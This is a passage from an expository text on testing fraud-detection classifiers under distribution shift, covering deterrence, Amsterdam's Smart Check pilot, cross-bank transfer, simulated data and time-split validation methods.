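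Tax and colleagues distinguish adversarial drift, in which fraudsters react to the system's decisions, from natural drift, in which genuine customers change their behaviour. Some sudden attacks fit neither category, and the cause of a drop in recall can't be identified from the drop alone.

The best evidence of a deliberate response by fraudsters comes from *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection*, a paper by Tan, Zhao and colleagues from the 2026 NDSS security conference. Several of its authors work at Ant Group, and the data come from a large online payment company. In January 2023, attacks on the company intensified and the share of money it lost to fraud doubled. Its risk department concluded that fraudsters had found weaknesses in the detection system and disguised their payments to exploit them. This explanation is the department's judgement, but it fits the sharp fall in a standard model's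 F1 that month, because an increase in ordinary fraud would have raised F1.

The researchers then tested a detector designed to withstand disguised payments, using data from late November 2022 to late January 2023. They report that its F1 was on average 67.5% higher than the standard model's. That figure is probably an average of daily improvements, so a few days when the standard model did very badly could dominate it. Across all the test data, they report a smaller gain of 25%, from 0.534 to 0.666.

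After the company began using the detector, the estimated cost to fraudsters rose by about 20% and daily attempts fell by 10–20%. The researchers say data from regulators confirm that attackers moved to other payment platforms, but they don't explain how they estimated the cost or say how long the decline lasted. There was no comparison group, so some of the decline might have happened without the detector.

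If these figures are right, deterrence does occur, but it is much weaker than in the example where 95% of attempts disappear. Starting from 1,000 attempts and 50 false alarms, a 20% drop in attempts would lower precision only from 95% to 94%. For the earlier classifier, the same drop would lower precision from 37.5% to 32%. A company whose precision has halved should therefore look for other causes before attributing the decline to deterrence.

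There is even less evidence about whether genuine customers adapt. Yeh and colleagues state that genuine customers don't actively adapt to defences, while Tan, Zhao and colleagues assume that those who are wrongly flagged will change their behaviour to keep using the service. Neither group measured this. If customers do adapt, a held-out test could overstate the false-positive rate in use, because some of the customers it wrongly flags would learn to avoid being flagged.

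A company could measure adaptation better by introducing a new classifier in some regions before others, but fraudsters who move between regions would distort the comparison. Suppose two regions each have 1,000 attempts a day, and a new classifier in one drives 100 of its attempts into the other. The company would see 900 attempts in the first region and 1,100 in the second, and might conclude that the classifier had prevented 200 attempts when it had prevented none.

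## Moving a classifier to a different population

A classifier can fail on its first day of use if the people it scores differ from the people it was trained on. This can happen when a bank buys a model trained on another bank's payments, or when a developer trains on simulated customers. It can also happen within one organisation. The city of Amsterdam, for example, trained a welfare-fraud model on people it had already investigated, then used it on everyone who applied.

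### Smart Check's training data and early tests

Amsterdam's caseworkers read each welfare application and send doubtful ones to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. The city designed a model called Smart Check to make this first selection in the caseworkers' place. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined the model with the city's cooperation. Smart Check used 15 features, such as assets and earlier benefits, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. It predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation.

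The training data for Amsterdam's welfare model came from 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people. The data excluded anyone the city had never investigated, which is another case of selective labels.

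Lighthouse gives example results for the original model. The last two rows of this table follow from the others:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False-positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| Recall (derived) | 44% | 59% |
| Share who were investigation-worthy (derived) | 47% | 60% |

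The last row shows that about half of these people deserved investigation, as in the training data, so they were not a normal sample of applicants.

The city also ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged (the second row of the table). Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch ones, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men 14% more likely than women. Caseworkers had the opposite bias, against Dutch applicants and women.

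To correct the model, the city reweighted the training cases. Among investigation-worthy applicants, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the others, it did the reverse. The gap between the two nationality groups almost disappeared, although the gap between parents and other applicants grew. Internal tests also showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. Before the pilot, the city stated in its *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model could select applications better than staff and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

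### The pilot on live applications

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model was supposed to reduce investigations, but it flagged more applications than caseworkers had. Women were now 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The city stopped the project that November because it could not rule out discrimination.

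Accounts differ on whether the model was better than the caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says it was no more effective. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that in the final evaluation the model appeared to be better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

The two accounts may be partly compatible. Lighthouse reports that the likelihood of finding investigation-worthy applications barely changed. If this refers to precision, the model could still have been better than caseworkers at identifying those applications. Suppose caseworkers would have flagged 112 of the 1,600 applications (7%) and been right about 50 of them, a precision of about 45%. If Smart Check flagged 160 and was right about 72, its precision was about the same, but it found 22 more applications worth investigating.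 If the city had kept only the 112 highest-scoring applications, precision would probably have been above 45%. But this can't explain the city's claim of fewer false positives, because the number of applications wrongly flagged would have risen from 62 to 88.

The comparison between the model and the caseworkers is weak. According to Lighthouse, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center article, however, describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model. If Lighthouse is right, any comparison has to use the caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

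### Why the early tests were misleading

The change in the share of cases that deserved investigation explains at least some of the extra flags. Suppose the model's scores were accurate on past investigations, where half the cases were positive, and that 7% of live applications deserved investigation. A score of 0.56 would then mean only a 9% chance that a live application deserved investigation, by the correction for prior shift given earlier. Lighthouse also concludes that the threshold was too low, and considers this easy to fix.

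Prior shift alone would have made the model flag far too many applicants. If 7% of each group deserved investigation, the model would flag 27% of Dutch applicants and 45% of non-Dutch ones at the recall and false-positive rates in the table. The real excess was probably smaller, because the negative cases in the past investigations were unusual. Most of the people whom investigators cleared had looked suspicious to a caseworker. Honest applicants in general look less suspicious, so the model should wrongly flag a smaller share of them.

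The city could have found the threshold problem without any new investigations by scoring every recent application, investigated or not, and counting how many scored above 0.56.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, because prior shift should have had the opposite effect. In the example data, 53% of Dutch and 40% of non-Dutch applicants did not deserve investigation. If the corrected model wrongly flagged the same share of all applicants in each group in such data, its false-positive rate must have been about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants (0.53/0.40). Nearly all live applicants in both groups are innocent, so the model should have wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 1.3 times as often as Dutch ones. In the pilot, however, it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often.

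Biased selection for investigation could account for this. If caseworkers had been quicker to investigate Dutch applicants, as the pattern of their errors suggests, this would have skewed the training data differently for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. A correction that balanced the two groups' errors among people under investigation would then not balance them among all applicants. The applicants may also have changed between 2022 and 2023.

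The reversal may also be partly due to chance. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 88 people, as in the example above, and the pilot had equal numbers of men and women. A gap of about 20% would then mean that 48 women and 40 men were wrongly flagged. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from women being 20% less likely than men to be wrongly flagged to 80% more likely. A 22% gap would be larger than the 95% margin of error only if the model had wrongly flagged about 320 people, a fifth of all applicants. The swing from a bias against men to a bias against women is larger than the 22% gap, but the earlier figure had a margin of error too.

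For nationality, the change between the last test and the pilot was smaller than a full reversal. The original model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, but the city piloted the corrected model, which had roughly equal error shares in its last test and then showed a gap against Dutch applicants in the pilot.

Lighthouse considers the drop in performance difficult to attribute. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the analysis relies on totals that the city calculated. The city also could not reproduce its own division into training and test data. Of the three explanations (selection, a change in applicants and chance), selection has the most support, because more than half of the training cases were positive and an ordinary stream of applications could not have had such a high share. The evidence on bias is too limited to choose between the three.

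### Moving between merchants and banks

A classifier's precision can differ between merchants even if it recognises fraud equally well at all of them. Allen (2025), in the Federal Reserve Board working paper *CardSim*, collects US figures showing that remote payments make up 36% of card payments but 63% of fraudulent ones, though the two figures come from different years. If the overall fraud rate is 0.2%, this implies a rate of 0.35% for remote payments and about 0.12% for in-person payments. The classifier from the first section, with a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 0.25%, had a precision of 37.5% on both kinds of payment combined. Its precision would be 51% at a merchant that sells only online and 26% at one that sells only in person.

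In practice, recall and the false-positive rate would also change, because remote fraud looks different from fraud in a shop. The arithmetic covers only the change that a team can calculate before it has labels from the new merchant.

Institutions also label fraud differently, which can change a classifier's measured performance even when the fraud and the classifier's output are the same. In the IEEE-CIS data, according to Allen, once someone reports a fraud on an account, all of its transactions count as fraudulent until the account closes or 120 days pass. Suppose a thief makes four payments with a stolen card, the cardholder disputes two of them, and a classifier flags those two and one of the others. A bank that labels all four as fraud would measure 75% recall and 100% precision, while a bank that labels only the disputed payments would measure 100% recall and 67% precision.

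Direct tests between banks are hard to arrange, since privacy rules and competition discourage banks from sharing payment data. The closest published test is in *Secure and Explainable Fraud Detection in Finance via Hierarchical Multi-source Dataset Distillation* (2025), in which the researchers trained random forests on one cluster of fraud data and tested them on another:

| Trained on | Tested on | Precision | Recall | AUC |
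|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | 67.2% | 2.6% | 0.512 |
| Cluster 1 | Cluster 3 | 92.7% | 10.3% | 0.551 |
| Cluster 2 | Cluster 1 | 22.5% | 5.5% | 0.525 |
| Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | 60.5% | 8.2% | 0.541 |
| Cluster 3 | Cluster 1 | 99.3% | 7.6% | 0.538 |
| Cluster 3 | Cluster 2 | 98.8% | 0.8% | 0.504 |

At least 89% of the frauds in each new cluster went undetected. But a cluster doesn't necessarily correspond to a bank, so the table shows how poorly a classifier can perform on a new population rather than what a typical bank should expect.

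The AUC values were probably calculated from yes-or-no decisions at a single threshold instead of from the scores. Every value is equal to, or just below, the average of 1 and the recall, which is what that calculation would give. So although the values are low, the forests may have ranked frauds above genuine cases quite well and used a threshold that was far too high for the new cluster. The rows for cluster 3 suggest this, because its forest was almost always right when it flagged a case but rarely flagged any. A lower threshold might have recovered much of the lost recall, and an AUC calculated from the scores would have shown whether it could.

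The researchers then added synthetic data based on all three clusters to the training data. This raised recall from 5.5% to 98.8% when they trained on cluster 2 and tested on cluster 1, but left it at about 10% when they trained on cluster 1 and tested on cluster 3. The added data contained information about the test cluster, as if a bank had shared synthetic data based on its records before buying the model. The improvement is therefore not evidence of better transfer to an unfamiliar institution.

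Research on detecting network attacks offers cleaner tests, although these attacks are not fraud. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) trained models on a 2017 dataset and tested them on its 2018 successor, which has the same features and types of attack. A random forest had an F1 of 0.776 and XGBoost only 0.381. XGBoost's alarms were correct 99.6% of the time, but it caught only 23.5% of attacks. Here too, a threshold that suited the old data may have been much too high for the new data.

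Moving a model can also mean losing features. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), a random forest was the best model when the training and test data came from the same dataset, but its accuracy was 38% on a different dataset. The two datasets shared only seven features, so the models had less information in the transfer tests, and some of the loss would have occurred even without any difference between the networks. A bank that imports a model has the same problem if it doesn't record everything the model uses. It can separate the effect of missing features from the effect of a different population by first retesting the model at its original bank with only the shared features.

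### What simulated payments leave out

Since real payment data are hard to obtain, many researchers use simulated data. Allen describes several simulators. PaySim imitates mobile-money payments based on a sample from an African provider. AMLSim plants money-laundering patterns in a network of payments, and AMLworld does so with more complex interactions between the participants. The simulator behind the Fraud Detection Handbook's examples uses three rules to label payments as fraud. It labels every payment above a certain amount, and every payment at a randomly chosen merchant for a time. It also picks some cardholders at random and, for two weeks, multiplies the amounts of some of their payments by five and labels those payments as fraud.

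A decision tree can learn the first rule exactly with a single split on the amount. Real fraud doesn't follow such a rule, so a high score on this data shows only that the model recovered a pattern the programmer put there. Such a test is useful for finding bugs or comparing running times, but it is weak evidence of how many real frauds the model would catch.

Allen's own simulator, CardSim, does not use fixed rules of this kind. It gives each cardholder a home, a typical spending level and an average number of daily payments, mostly based on US survey data. It then simulates payments and calculates each one's odds of being fraudulent from five features: the type of card, whether the payment is remote, the amount, the distance from home and the time of day.

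$$\text{odds of fraud} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\prod_{i=1}^{5}\frac{p(x_i\mid\text{fraud})}{p(x_i\mid\text{genuine})}$$

For example, credit cards account for 57% of frauds and about 38% of genuine payments, a ratio of 1.5. The ratio for remote payments is about 1.8. With a fraud rate of 1%, the starting odds of fraud are 1 to 99. Multiplying these odds by both ratios gives a remote credit-card payment about a 2.6% chance of being fraud, before accounting for the other three features. This assumes that the features are unrelated within each class, which Allen acknowledges is unrealistic.

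CardSim then ranks all payments by these odds and labels the top 1% as fraud. This makes simulated fraud easier to separate from legitimate payments than real fraud is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 payments each have a 5% chance of being fraud and the other 900, which look more ordinary, each have a 0.56% chance. In reality, about five frauds would come from each group, but CardSim would label ten payments from the first group and none from the second. The effect is visible in Allen's results, where credit cards account for 69% of simulated frauds instead of the 57% used in the formula. Allen suggests other causes, including the assumption that features are unrelated, but the ranking alone would be enough to cause this increase.

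In a test on 3.16 million simulated payments, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.997, a precision of 77% and a recall of 65%. By design, the test leaves out several difficulties of real fraud detection. Cardholders never change their behaviour, and every label is correct and available immediately. Each payment's label is also independent of the others, so one fraud on a card doesn't make another more likely. Allen points out that features based on how recently or how often a card was used therefore don't affect the results.

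Allen tested the models on the last 30% of payments and also with cross-validation, which rotates the test set through the data and ignores dates. The results were very similar, as they had to be, because nothing in CardSim changes over time. Their agreement is therefore no reason to ignore dates when testing on real payments.

*ChequeMark* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system developed at the Royal Bank of Canada to detect fraudulent cheques in after-hours business deposits. The system combines XGBoost with two other models. On synthetic deposits under a simulated shift, its F1 was 83.8%, compared with 82.8% for XGBoost alone. Xu and colleagues conclude that the system is more robust to distribution shift, but a one-point lead on synthetic deposits is weak support for that. They also based each model's weight on its average precision on the test set, so the test labels influenced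 the combined system.

### Training on synthetic data and testing on real data

The Bank Account Fraud datasets come from a generator trained on real cases rather than from a programmer's formula. Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022), in *Turning the Tables*, started with applications to open an account at one large bank, some of them made with stolen or invented identities. They added noise to protect the applicants' privacy, then trained a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one produces artificial records and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They used it to produce six datasets of a million applications each, covering eight months.

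The generator learned the month of each application along with the other features, so the datasets can reproduce some of the real changes over time. CardSim cannot do this, but its users can read and change the rules it uses to produce fraud, whereas the generator's rules cannot be listed.

Jesus and colleagues also had the real applications, so they could measure how well a model moves between the two. They trained on the first six months, tested on the last two and set each threshold to give a false-positive rate of 5%:

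| Trained on | Tested on | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 75.4% |
| Synthetic | Real | 62.7% |
| Synthetic | Synthetic | 56.0% |
| Real | Synthetic | 37.2% |

A bank that trained on the synthetic data would lose nearly 13 points of recall compared with training on its own records. The synthetic-trained model had a recall of 56.0% on the synthetic test and did almost seven points better on real applications, so this is one of the cases where a held-out score was too low.

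The likely reason is that synthetic frauds are harder to recognise. The two features most correlated with fraud in the real data had correlations of 0.090 and 0.089 there, but only 0.050 and 0.037 in the synthetic data. More than half of the other features had slightly stronger correlations in the synthetic data. A model trained on synthetic applications can still learn those two signs of fraud, which are clearer in real applications. A model trained on real applications probably relies on them more, along with finer patterns that the generator did not reproduce, and does badly when they are weak or missing. Privacy noise explains only part of the difference, because Jesus and colleagues chose a level that lowered recall on real data by about five points.

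The 62.7% is also the result of careful selection. Jesus and colleagues trained 70 generators and discarded 20 that could not reproduce how applications and fraud varied by month. They then chose one with the highest recall when both training and test data were synthetic. Across the generators they analysed, models trained on synthetic data had an average recall of only 30.9% on real applications. A generator's match to the real data's distributions and correlations did not predict how well models trained on its output would perform. Someone who receives a synthetic dataset therefore can't judge it by its summary statistics and needs to test on real cases.

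Even that test covered only new applications to the same bank in the same eight months. Jesus and colleagues warn against using models trained on their datasets to detect real fraud, because fraud patterns change quickly and depend on the setting.

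## Splitting the test set by time

A time split tests the classifier on payments made after all those in its training data, as in deployment. Date order alone isn't enough, because the test can still use labels or features that the bank would not have had at the time.

### The procedure, with dates

The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Validation strategies* uses simulated card payments from 2018, with labels that take a week to arrive. Suppose a classifier goes live on 8 August:

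1. The team trains it on payments from 25–31 July, the newest week with complete labels.
2. The team leaves out 1–7 August, because on 8 August it would not yet know which of those payments were frauds. This gap equals the label delay.
3. The team tests on 8–14 August. The last labels for that week arrive on 21 August, so the score is not available before then.
4. The team computes each feature from what the bank knew when the payment arrived. For a payment on 10 August, a shop's fraud rate can include frauds only up to 3 August.
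5. The team removes payments on cards that the bank would already have blocked. If the bank learned on 5 August of a fraud on 29 July, that card drops out of the test. If it learned on 10 August of a fraud on 3 August, the card's payments count until 10 August but not afterwards.

The training labels should also be the ones the bank had on 8 August. If a cardholder did not dispute a 30 July payment until 20 August, the training data should still list it as genuine. But a fraud in the test week should count as fraud however late the dispute arrives.

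The gap has to cover everything that delays the use of new data. At the Luxembourg bank that Simonetto and colleagues studied, a realistic gap is 38 days. If the live classifier also learns from investigators' verdicts during the gap, the training data should include those verdicts but no other labels from that period. Leaving out the gap can make the test overstate performance. In the study by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, delaying labels by a week led the classifier to find five fewer fraudulent cards in every 100 checked.

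*Explainable Graph Neural Networks for Interbank Contagion Surveillance* (2026) describes a test on card transactions that follows some of these steps. The researchers moved each boundary so that no timestamp fell on both sides of it, built features only from strictly earlier transactions, and ran the main test once, after fixing every setting. But they left no gap, which is realistic only if the bank learns every label immediately. Also, 97.9% of the test transactions came from cards that appear in the training data, so the score mostly reflects performance on familiar cards.

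### Prequential validation

The team must also choose settings, such as a decision tree's maximum depth (the number of checks it can apply in a row). It can't use the test week for this, so it repeats the same split two weeks earlier. It trains a model with each candidate setting on 11–17 July, skips a week, and scores the models on 25–31 July. It then retrains the best one on 25–31 July so that the final model learns from the newest labelled week.

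One week may be unusual. Prequential validation moves the whole arrangement back a week at a time and averages the scores. For a tree of depth 2, the handbook's results are:

| Training | Gap | Scored on | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–17 July | 18–24 July | 25–31 July | 0.524 |
| 4–10 July | 11–17 July | 18–24 July | 0.585 |
| 27 June–3 July | 4–10 July | 11–17 July | 0.543 |
| 20–26 June | 27 June–3 July | 4–10 July | 0.548 |

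The average is 0.550, with a standard deviation of 0.022. The handbook also tries a less demanding alternative, which trains models on random 70% samples of one training week and scores them all on the same validation week. The standard deviation is then only 0.006, because this method leaves out the differences between weeks. A team that used it as a margin of error would be far too confident about the next week.

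Four weeks is still a small sample, and the weeks are not independent. In the handbook's simulation, a compromised shop stays compromised for some time, so neighbouring weeks share many of the same frauds. Going back further would add weeks, but in real data older weeks may no longer resemble the present.

### How well validation predicted the next period

The handbook compares validation scores for 25–31 July with scores for 8–14 August, after retraining:

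| Tree depth | Average precision, validation | Average precision, next period | AUC, validation | AUC, next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.524 | 0.496 | 0.775 | 0.763 |
| 3 | 0.538 | 0.562 | 0.778 | 0.795 |
| 6 | 0.532 | 0.588 | 0.798 | 0.817 |
| 50 | 0.324 | 0.309 | 0.820 | 0.788 |

The validation score was slightly too high at depth 2 and too low by 0.056 at depth 6, so a time split can understate later performance as well as overstate it. Averaging over four weeks didn't remove the difference at depth 6, where the average was 0.537 over the validation weeks and 0.585 over the test weeks.

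This difference probably reflects which shops and cardholders the simulator happened to pick rather than drift, because the simulator applies the same three fraud rules throughout. The example therefore gives an idea of how much a time-split score can vary when the fraud rules stay the same, but doesn't show how reliable the score is under real drift.

The choice of metric mattered more than the choice of week. A team that chose by average precision would pick depth 3 and get an average precision of 0.562 in the next period, close to the best result of 0.588. A team that chose by AUC would pick depth 50 and get an average precision of 0.309. Depth 50 was not the best by AUC in that period either, since depth 6 had the highest AUC. Averaging AUC over four weeks also selects depth 50.

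The depth-50 tree scores every payment 0 or 1, so its AUC equals (1 + recall − false-positive rate)/2. Its AUC of 0.820 therefore means a recall of about 64%, and its average precision of 0.324 implies that about half of its alerts were false. These false alerts make up less than 1% of genuine payments, so they hardly reduce the AUC, but they would take up half of the investigators' time.

### TESSERACT: scoring a whole deployment period

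A test on the week after launch doesn't show how a classifier will do a year later. Researchers who detect malicious Android apps have studied longer periods. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) set three conditions for a realistic test:

- Every training app is older than every test app.
- Within each test period, the malicious and harmless apps come from the same dates. Otherwise a classifier can learn to tell old apps from new ones. A fraud team would break this rule if it combined five years of archived frauds with last month's genuine payments.
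- The share of malicious apps in the test set matches the share in the real world, which they put at about 10%.

The third condition matters even when the test data is newer than the training data. One random forest, trained on mostly malicious apps and tested on later apps, had an F1 of 0.30 when 10% of the test apps were malicious and 0.96 when 90% were. Flagging every app in the second test would give an F1 of 0.95.

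The conditions don't include a gap between the training and test periods to allow for late labels. Pendlebury and colleagues cite a finding that antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle, yet they trained on all of 2014 and tested from January 2015. Their scores for the early months may therefore be too high.

To summarise a long test, they split it into N periods, usually months, compute a measure such as F1 for each, and take the area under the resulting curve. If the scores are $f_1$ to $f_N$, the result is

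$$AUT=\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}f_1+f_2+\dots+f_{N-1}+\tfrac{1}{2}f_N}{N-1}$$

AUT stands for "area under time". It gives every month equal weight, however many frauds the month contains, except that the first and last months get half weight. If recall is 80%, 80% and 20% in three successive months, AUT is (40% + 80% + 10%)/2 = 65%, while the ordinary average is 60%. AUT would therefore show more of the Bitcoin collapse than the overall scores did, although a period with only three frauds would add a lot of noise.

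Cross-validation, which ignores dates, gave a linear model an F1 of 0.91 and a random forest 0.83. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained them on data from 2014 and tested them on the next two years, AUT was only 0.58 and 0.32. The linear model and a neural network scored about the same in cross-validation, but the neural network did better when tested in date order, with an AUT of 0.64.

That advantage did not last. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, used a larger sample of apps and tested the linear model and the neural network over four years:

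| Test period | Linear model, AUT of F1 | Neural network, AUT of F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| All four years | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The neural network led only in the second year. The linear model's decline was also uneven. In three-month windows, its score fell to 0.31 in early 2017, recovered to 0.55 in July–September 2018 and dropped to 0.14 in the last three months of that year. For a team that retrains every three months, the first few months after training, when the linear model was ahead, are more relevant than a four-year average. Fraud classifiers may decline faster or slower than Android malware classifiers, so these figures don't apply to payments.

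### Training cutoff against test period

A team that has stored several generations of a classifier can compare all of them on all periods. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, arrange the results in a temporal drift matrix:

$$M_{ij}=\text{performance on period } j \text{ of the model trained on data up to period } i$$

They used it for portraits, product reviews and scientific papers. For a fraud classifier, the matrix might contain these invented recall figures, all at the same false-positive rate:

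| Trained on data up to | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 80% | 70% | 48% |
| Second quarter | 79% | 78% | 54% |
| Third quarter | 78% | 77% | 60% |

Along the first row, recall falls from 80% to 48% as the model gets older. But even a model trained on data that includes the third quarter reaches only 60% in the last test period. So the model's age accounts for 12 of the 32 lost points, which is the most that retraining could recover. The other 20 come from fraud that is harder to detect even with fresh training data, and recovering them would require something else, such as better features.

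Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, turn this comparison into a ratio. They divide the accuracy of a model trained at time t and tested at time τ by the accuracy of a model trained on τ itself:

$$g(t,\tau)=\frac{A(t,\tau)}{A(\tau,\tau)}$$

If we use recall instead of accuracy, the old model in the example has a ratio of 48/60 = 0.8 in the third quarter. Iovine and colleagues also measure how long the ratio stays above a chosen level, which could help a fraud team decide how often to retrain.

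The diagonal of the matrix is its weakest part for fraud. Holzinger and Colletti choose the diagonal's test cases at random from the same period as the newest training cases. Payments from one stolen card could then appear in both the training and test sets, which would raise the diagonal scores and make old models look worse by comparison than they are. A live model also could not have had labels from the same period as the payments it was scoring. A fairer reference is the newest model the bank could have used, trained on data from before the gap.

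### Random and time splits on the same data

Few comparisons on fraud data have been published, and most concern Bitcoin. As described earlier, a time split lowered the average precision of Uddin's transaction model from 0.986 to 0.808, and the F1 of Liang and colleagues' random forest for addresses from 0.846 to 0.257. *Towards Quantum-Ready Blockchain Fraud Detection via Ensemble Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports a much smaller effect. Its combined model had a recall above 70% on a random split, with a false-positive rate below 1%, and only slightly lower recall on a time split.

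The random-split score is usually higher than the time-split score, but it isn't always the upper bound that paper takes it to be. Liang and colleagues' logistic regression scored higher on the time split than on the random split. It also ranked below the forest on the random split but above it on the time split.

In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) made a wider comparison using eight datasets of the kind that companies work with, for tasks such as predicting loan default and delivery times. None is about fraud. They made three time splits and three random splits of each dataset, with the same numbers of training, validation and test cases, and trained four kinds of model on each.

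The ranking of the models changed on some datasets. XGBoost's lead over neural networks generally shrank on the time splits, and Rubachev and colleagues suggest that it may have benefited from leakage across dates in the random splits. In their main comparison, which used only time splits, XGBoost still had a better average rank (2.9) than the best single neural network (3.8).

A model can score higher on a random split than on a time split for more than one reason. With a random split, the training data may contain near-copies of the test cases, and it is also as recent as the test data. Only the near-copies are leakage in the narrow sense. A bank that retrains often would keep part of the benefit of recent data, so the gap between the two scores can overstate how much performance the bank would lose in use.

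Rubachev and colleagues also found that researchers often can't make the comparison. Of 100 datasets in existing collections, 53 had no other faults and could have changed over time, but only 15 had the dates needed to split them by time.

### The case for random validation

Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, report a result that seems to count against time splits. Rubachev and colleagues had split the older data in the TabReD datasets by time, training on the earlier part and validating on the later part. When Cai and Ye split the same data into training and validation sets at random instead, the models did 2.17% better on average across 11 methods.

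They give two reasons. The first is training lag. A time-ordered validation set uses the newest data, so the model never learns from it. In an experiment with three neural network methods, moving the training data closer to the test period while keeping the same validation and test sets improved results by 1.62%. The second is validation bias. The validation period comes right after the training period, while the test period comes later, so validation favours models that do well only in the short term. Reducing this mismatch improved results by 0.59%.

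Cai and Ye relied on a time split to show that random validation works. In every comparison, they used the same test set, which came after all the training and validation data. If they had also drawn the test cases at random, they could not have known whether the models would do better on later data.

Suppose a bank develops a model on labelled payments from January to June, leaves July as a gap, and tests on August. It may divide the January to June data in whatever way produces the best model. If validation on a random split gives a recall of 85% and the August test gives 70%, the chosen settings may still be the best available, but the bank should expect a recall of about 70% in use.

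However, random validation increased the standard deviation of the results by 154% on average compared with the original time split, and by 456% for XGBoost, though perhaps from a small base. Cai and Ye propose training on the newest data and validating on the oldest. This performed as well as random validation, with a gain of 2.18%, and increased the standard deviation by only 17%. It assumes that data change in much the same way backwards as forwards, which is doubtful for fraud that starts or stops suddenly.

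The benefit may also be smaller for fraud teams. The handbook's procedure retrains the chosen model on the validation week, which already removes much of the training lag. Rubachev and colleagues did not retrain in this way. Because fraud data contain repeated cards and campaigns, random validation could favour models that recognise them. It could also lead to a bad threshold, because if familiar cards make the validation frauds score too high, a threshold that catches 80% of them will catch a smaller share in use. A team that picks settings with a random split should therefore set the threshold on a later period.

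### What a time split cannot show

A later test period contains only the kinds of fraud that happened in it. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) measures how much this can matter for network attacks. The researchers trained on the earliest 70% of each type of traffic and tested on the latest 30%. Separately, they left each type of attack out of training in turn and measured how much of it the models detected:

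| Model | Known types, random split | Known types, time split | Left-out types, time split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100% | 99.5% | 69.6% |
| XGBoost | 100% | 99.8% | 37.2% |
| Convolutional neural network | 99.9% | 96.2% | 18.2% |

The time split hardly reduced detection by the two tree-based models, although it raised their false-positive rates from 1.0% to about 1.5%. By design, it kept every type of attack in training. A split at a single calendar date would exclude any types that began later. A fraud team can test the effect of excluding a type by removing all card-testing attacks, for example, from training and measuring recall on them. The result would be a rough guide to how the classifier might handle a new type of fraud, since nobody knows how much the new type will resemble the old ones.

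A time split also tests a model on only one historical sequence of events, and the result can depend heavily on where the test begins. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) compares random and time splits for predicting clicks on advertisements. With one start date, AUC was about 0.014 higher under the random split for all three models. With another, the difference was less than 0.001 in either direction. A researcher who tried only the second date might have concluded that splitting by time makes no difference. Even a good result on a later period may not last. In the Bitcoin study by Khaleghpour and McKinney, average precision was 0.925 in the first period after training and 0.537 in the next. Testing several start dates helps, but it cannot cover future events.

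A time split leaves out blocked payments, just as a random split does, because the old model will have blocked the easy frauds in the later period too. The bank therefore still needs to release some payments at random.

Finally, a later test period can overstate performance if a team uses it repeatedly to choose between models. With 200 frauds and a true recall of 75%, the standard error of measured recall is about three points. If a team tried 20 equally good models and the errors in their measured recall were independent, the highest-scoring model would appear nearly six points better than it is. Models tested on the same frauds have correlated errors, so the real effect is smaller, and the Kaggle evidence described earlier suggests that it is often modest.

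Repeated use of the same test period can also fit a model to the events of that period, such as a single large campaign. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns against this in research on network attacks, where some researchers use the test period to choose the best saved version of a model or its threshold. Fraud teams can avoid the problem fairly easily because they get new labelled payments every week. They can tune the model on older periods, fix every setting, and then score it once on the newest period.

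### What banking supervisors require

Supervisors call testing on a later period "out-of-time" testing. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced the main US guidance, a framework from 2011, with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new guidance also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

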